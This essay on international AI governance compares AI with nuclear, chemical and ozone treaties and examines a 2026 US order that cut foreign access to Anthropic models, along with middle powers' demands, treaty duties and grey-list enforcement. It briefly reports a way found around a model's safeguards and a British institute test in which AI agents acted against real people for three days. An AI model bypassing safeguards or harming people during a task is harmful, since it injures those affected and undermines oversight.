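Inspectors can check for stolen uranium by weighing what goes into a plant and what comes out. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, and a theft of that size would leave a store short by the same amount. This method would not reveal the theft of an AI model, because a thief who copies the model leaves the original where it was. A model is also easier to share than uranium, since the thief can make a thousand more copies for almost no money.

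Khan's centrifuge designs could also be copied freely, and once they had passed from country to country, nobody could get them back. But Libya still needed thousands of precisely made parts, and officials could seize a ship full of them. A published training method is like those designs, because a developer still needs chips to use it. A published model is much closer to a finished centrifuge, and it runs on a single server.

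For the misuse of AI, biological weapons are a closer comparison than nuclear ones. Microbes reproduce, much as AI models can be copied, small laboratories are easy to hide, and the same skills can be used to make medicines or weapons. But governments have never agreed on inspections for biological weapons. The United States has suggested that AI could help with verification, and in 2025 it encouraged countries to join an American-led initiative on AI verification, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

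Other countries can detect cheating on the ozone and test-ban treaties. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and air samples from South Korea and Japan later helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell. Seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion from other continents. A very large data centre might show up in satellite images or electricity records, but monitoring stations abroad could not detect a modest AI training run.

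States have also found it easier to give up things they could do without. By the 1990s most armies thought chemical weapons were of little use, and companies had found substitutes for CFCs. Many governments expect advanced AI to make them richer and more secure, and they have no harmless substitute for being ahead in it.

The largest difference between AI and these earlier cases may be time. The NPT could work for 22 years without France and China because building a bomb remained difficult. If the United States and China stopped training larger models, a well-equipped developer elsewhere might catch up within a year or two. Even the Montreal Protocol, which moved quickly, took 16 months to enter into force after it opened for signature, and China and India took several more years to join.

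## What other countries would ask for, and what they could carry out

If a treaty had only a year or two to bring in the countries it needed, it would have to offer them something quickly. Governments outside the United States and China mostly want access to the best models, a share in decisions, freedom to build their own systems, and protection against a supplier that might cut them off. Meeting those demands might persuade countries to sign, but their ability to carry out the treaty in their data centres, courts and ports would depend on their laws, staff and money.

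### When Washington cut off foreign users

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Mythos 5 model and to Fable 5, a public version with more safeguards. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

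The letter gave no details of the security concern. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic understood officials had learned of a method Amazon researchers had found for getting around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, said the method had revealed only a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find.

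By 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. His letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), covered named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list had more than 100 companies and federal agencies, all based in the United States. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

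The order came less than two weeks after Anthropic had extended Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI in the same period to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

The controls lasted only 18 days, but they showed foreign governments that Washington can cut off their access to a model hosted in the United States. Reddie observes that the models stayed on American servers, and only the ability to use them crossed borders. A ministry running an open-weight model on its own server would have kept its access. Governments that want to avoid a repeat therefore have a reason to prefer open-weight models or to train their own, and both would be much harder to supervise under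 a safety treaty than a hosted service.

Anthropic objected that this order did not follow a transparent, fair process based on technical facts, but it did not object to the government having a power to block unsafe models. Foreign governments could demand that a treaty provide the same kind of process, with safeguards such as written reasons within a few days and a quick appeal.

### How much restraint access can buy

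Winter-Levy and his co-authors, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, think middle powers should plan around two variables: how fast the best models improve, and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives. Fast progress with a large gap produces what they call "Chokepoint World", in which one company or a few have systems that nobody can easily copy, and the United States has both the means and the motive to restrict access. They call the other three combinations "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage".

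The frontier premium also affects what a treaty could offer. Let *g* be what a country gains from using the best hosted models instead of the best free ones, and *k* the cost of the treaty's duties, including any projects it must give up. Access alone is enough to persuade the country if

*g* > *k*.

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trailed the leading models by about four months in early 2026. For a government that mainly wants to translate forms or summarise medical records, the gain from closing that gap, *g*, is small. In Chokepoint World, *g* would be large, but the United States would be most reluctant to share.

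A treaty could raise *g* by banning the publication of dangerous open-weight models, because members would lose their free alternative to newer hosted models. They would also depend more on the companies that host those models. A government that had watched the events of June would probably agree to the ban only if it had a firm guarantee of supply.

Governments are already looking for other protection. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a Stanford memo, describes how control over the way AI is built, deployed and governed at home has gone from a niche concern to a widely shared priority. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends approaches including specialising in one part of the supply chain and aligning with one of the two AI superpowers. Winter-Levy and his co-authors consider a position at a supply-chain chokepoint valuable in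 almost every future. The Netherlands has such a position and Kenya does not, so the Netherlands would have much more leverage in negotiating a treaty.

### India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Kenya

| Country | Has signed or joined | Not among the signatories or members of | Main request or interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | San Francisco Declaration | Call for Control, World AI Cooperation Organization | Freedom to catch up |
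| Brazil | World AI Cooperation Organization | Call for Control, San Francisco Declaration | A UN forum, and models of its own |
| United Arab Emirates | Call for Control, San Francisco Declaration | – | Advanced chips |
| Kenya | Call for Control | San Francisco Declaration | Expertise and trusted testing |

The table uses the original lists of signatories for the Call and the declaration, and both may have gained names since.

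India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told the Paris summit in February 2025 that governing AI also meant ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South. The Tribune's commentary *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) says India has consistently argued against rules that would freeze the gap in capabilities. It suggests, as its own explanation rather than the government's, that India stayed out of the Call for Control to keep its options open, and out of the Chinese-led organisation because of mutual distrust.

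India's worry about a frozen gap applies to the MIRI draft. If every country had to limit training to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, American companies could keep using models they had already trained with 100 times as much computation, and Indian companies could never train models to match. India would need access to those American models, or some other compensation, before it could call the rule equal.

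Joining would also change a lot inside India. By late 2025 its national AI programme had arranged access to more than 38,000 AI chips for Indian researchers and companies. The draft would require India to monitor the clusters that contain many of these chips.

Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, said in July 2025 that AI must not become a privilege of a few countries or a tool of manipulation for billionaires. He was hosting the BRICS group of emerging economies, whose leaders called for AI governance centred on the United Nations. India and the Emirates also belong to BRICS, so three of the four countries have endorsed a central role for the UN. In 2024 Brazil announced a 23-billion-real AI plan that includes a supercomputer and models trained in Portuguese. Brazil may be missing from the Call's original list because it disagreed, or only because nobody asked it in time.

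The Emirates signed both the Call, which asks for mandatory testing, and the American declaration, which, as reprinted in Tulsa Today, endorses "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies". The country has already accepted limits in exchange for access to American technology. G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024 under an agreement backed by the US and Emirati governments. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips if it met security and reporting requirements.

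The G42 deal is the best existing example in AI of giving access in exchange for restraint. The United States mostly wanted to keep the chips away from China, and it did not ask G42 to limit the size of its models. But a treaty could attach its own conditions to the same kind of licence.

Kenya's president, William Ruto, signed the Call. The version published by Finland's president asks governments to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". Kenya was also a founding member of an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024. The Oxford survey of public cloud hubs found none in Kenya, so the country would have little to change at first except its laws against misuse.

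### What China and the United States offer

China presents its offer as cooperation under the UN. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes the organisation as an independent intergovernmental body that will follow the purposes of the UN Charter and work to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. The day after the 29 countries signed, Xi Jinping announced 5,000 AI training places for developing countries and promised to work with regional organisations in South-East Asia, Africa and the Arab world. He also called for human control of AI and opposed stretching the idea of national security to cover AI, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026).

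If the 134 countries of the G77, the main group of developing states, shared 5,000 places equally, each would get about 37. That would help a small ministry but would not staff a national testing institute. Chinese companies' open-weight models are probably the more valuable part of what China provides, since users can keep them whatever the Chinese government later decides.

The phrase "UN-led" also doesn't settle who would hold power. China has one vote in the General Assembly, which cannot bind members on AI, but it has a veto in the Security Council, which can pass binding resolutions. The World Internet Conference says export controls and "technological blockades" have made countries less willing to cooperate on AI safety. China has long complained about those controls, so it might ask for their removal as a condition of joining a treaty, while the treaty's supporters would want to keep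 controls on countries that stayed out.

The United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024, and China sponsored another on capacity-building that July, both adopted without a vote. The Trump administration now rejects global governance of AI and offers trade instead. In July 2025 Trump ordered a programme to export American chips, models and applications together. The State Department said that Pax Silica would reduce "coercive dependencies" and was not meant to isolate any country, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Six months later, the June order showed that countries relying on American suppliers are also dependent.

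American suppliers have the better models and chips, which matters most to the Emirates, but Brazil cares more that China's offer restricts governments less. Neither offer gives other countries a vote on the limits for American or Chinese developers.

### The least a party would have to do

A party with no frontier developer would still have at least four duties:

- **Register large chip clusters.** The government would have to know who owned them, where they were and who rented them. An eight-chip H100 server uses about 10 kilowatts. A cluster of 1,000 chips therefore needs about 1.3 megawatts before cooling, which an electricity company would notice. The 16 chips at MIRI's threshold need only 20 kilowatts, so officials would have to find them through customs and sales records.
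- **Criminalise prohibited work.** Parliament would have to ban training above the limit and the misuse of dangerous models, and prosecutors would need someone who could explain the evidence to a court.
- **Report incidents.** Officials would need a contact point that worked day and night, and a legal power to make companies tell them about a breach.
- **Admit inspectors.** The government would have to issue visas quickly, give inspectors a legal right to enter private buildings and protect the business secrets they saw.

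Writing these rules would be easier than carrying them out. Even Australia learned of the Medicare breach only from OpenAI, so a poorer country's incident reports would depend heavily on warnings from developers.

The International Atomic Energy Agency reduces the burden on roughly 100 countries with little or no nuclear material through a "small quantities protocol", which suspends most of the routine checks. The agency tightened the standard text in 2005 because the old version left inspectors with no practical way to confirm that a country still qualified. An AI treaty could excuse Kenya from most reporting while it had no large clusters, as long as inspectors could visit and the exemption ended when someone started to build one.

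#### Staff and budgets

The UN panel found that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Government funding for this work varies enormously, even among countries that have a safety institute.

| Country | Public funding for its AI safety institute or safety programme | Rough yearly amount in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £66 million a year | 85 million |
| United States | Up to $10 million in the 2024 budget | 10 million |
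| Canada | C$50 million over five years | 7 million |
| India | 204.6 million rupees over five years | 0.5 million |

These figures come from announcements in 2024 and 2025, and budgets may have changed since. The Indian figure is the part of the national AI programme reserved for safe and trusted AI, which is about 0.2 per cent of the total, compared with about 44 per cent for computing power.

Money does not guarantee competence either. In July 2026, the British institute, with by far the largest budget of the four, took three days to notice that agents in its own test were acting against real people and organisations.

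Most parties could do without an institute like that. They need customs officers who recognise an AI server, and a few specialists to work with visiting inspectors, while an international body does the difficult testing. If 150 countries each hired ten experts in frontier models, they would need 1,500 people from a small and expensive profession. A shared team of 200 could probably do the work better. But India is unlikely to trust a team whose members all come from the United States and China, so the body would have to recruit and train people from many countries. Xi's training places and similar American or European programmes could help with that.

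### Does access spread the danger?

If countries demand AI in return for signing, the treaty might spread the capability it is meant to contain. How serious this is depends on what they get.

Giving countries access to a hosted model spreads its capabilities the least, because the developer can still watch for misuse and close accounts, although customers can train their own models on its answers. If the developer handed over the weights, it would permanently lose that control.

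Chips fall in between. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, the 35,000 Blackwell chips licensed for G42 could complete a run at MIRI's limit in

10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (35,000 × 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4) ≈ 29,000 seconds, or about eight hours.

A treaty could allow chips on that scale only if inspectors could see how their owner used them. The objection therefore applies strongly to giving away weights or unmonitored chips, and much less to hosted services.

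The supplier of a hosted service can cut it off, which makes the service safer for everyone else but is also what its users fear. A treaty could narrow the grounds for cutting off access. Suppose the United States could suspend a party's access at once in an emergency, but had to show its evidence to a technical panel within 72 hours and restore access after ten days unless the panel agreed that the danger was real. If the panel had found the June evidence as weak as Anthropic did, foreign users would have regained access by 22 June, more than a week before they did.

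Someone would have to decide what counts as a serious flaw. Bove reports that after the restrictions ended, Anthropic said it would work with three other American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, on a common scale for rating ways around a model's safeguards. The Tribune advises India to help define an "incident" and a "capability threshold" now, before the United States and China settle the terms between themselves.

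### Do countries ignore rules that others wrote?

The Tribune also warns that the US-China dialogue could become an effort to set rules for everyone else. Governments that had no part in writing a treaty might refuse to sign it, or sign it and do nothing to carry it out.

One precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its standards. The task force publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious failings, and banks are more suspicious of customers from those countries.

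The Emirates went onto the list in 2022, although it had no seat of its own on the task force. It increased fines and prosecutions and came off in February 2024. It responded to rules that others had written because ignoring them threatened its business as a financial centre. Kenya, which also had no seat, went onto the list the day the Emirates came off.

Countries changed their laws more readily than their practice. In 2022 the task force reported that 76 per cent of the countries it had assessed had satisfactory rules on paper, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but many still applied them poorly. An AI treaty written by a few governments could have a similar result, with many countries passing new laws but far fewer having trained inspectors to enforce them.

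A grey list for AI would also need someone to put pressure on listed countries, as banks do under the financial grey list. Chip suppliers could put that pressure on the Emirates, which wants to keep buying the newest hardware. They would have much less influence over a country content to run open-weight models on a few servers it already owned.
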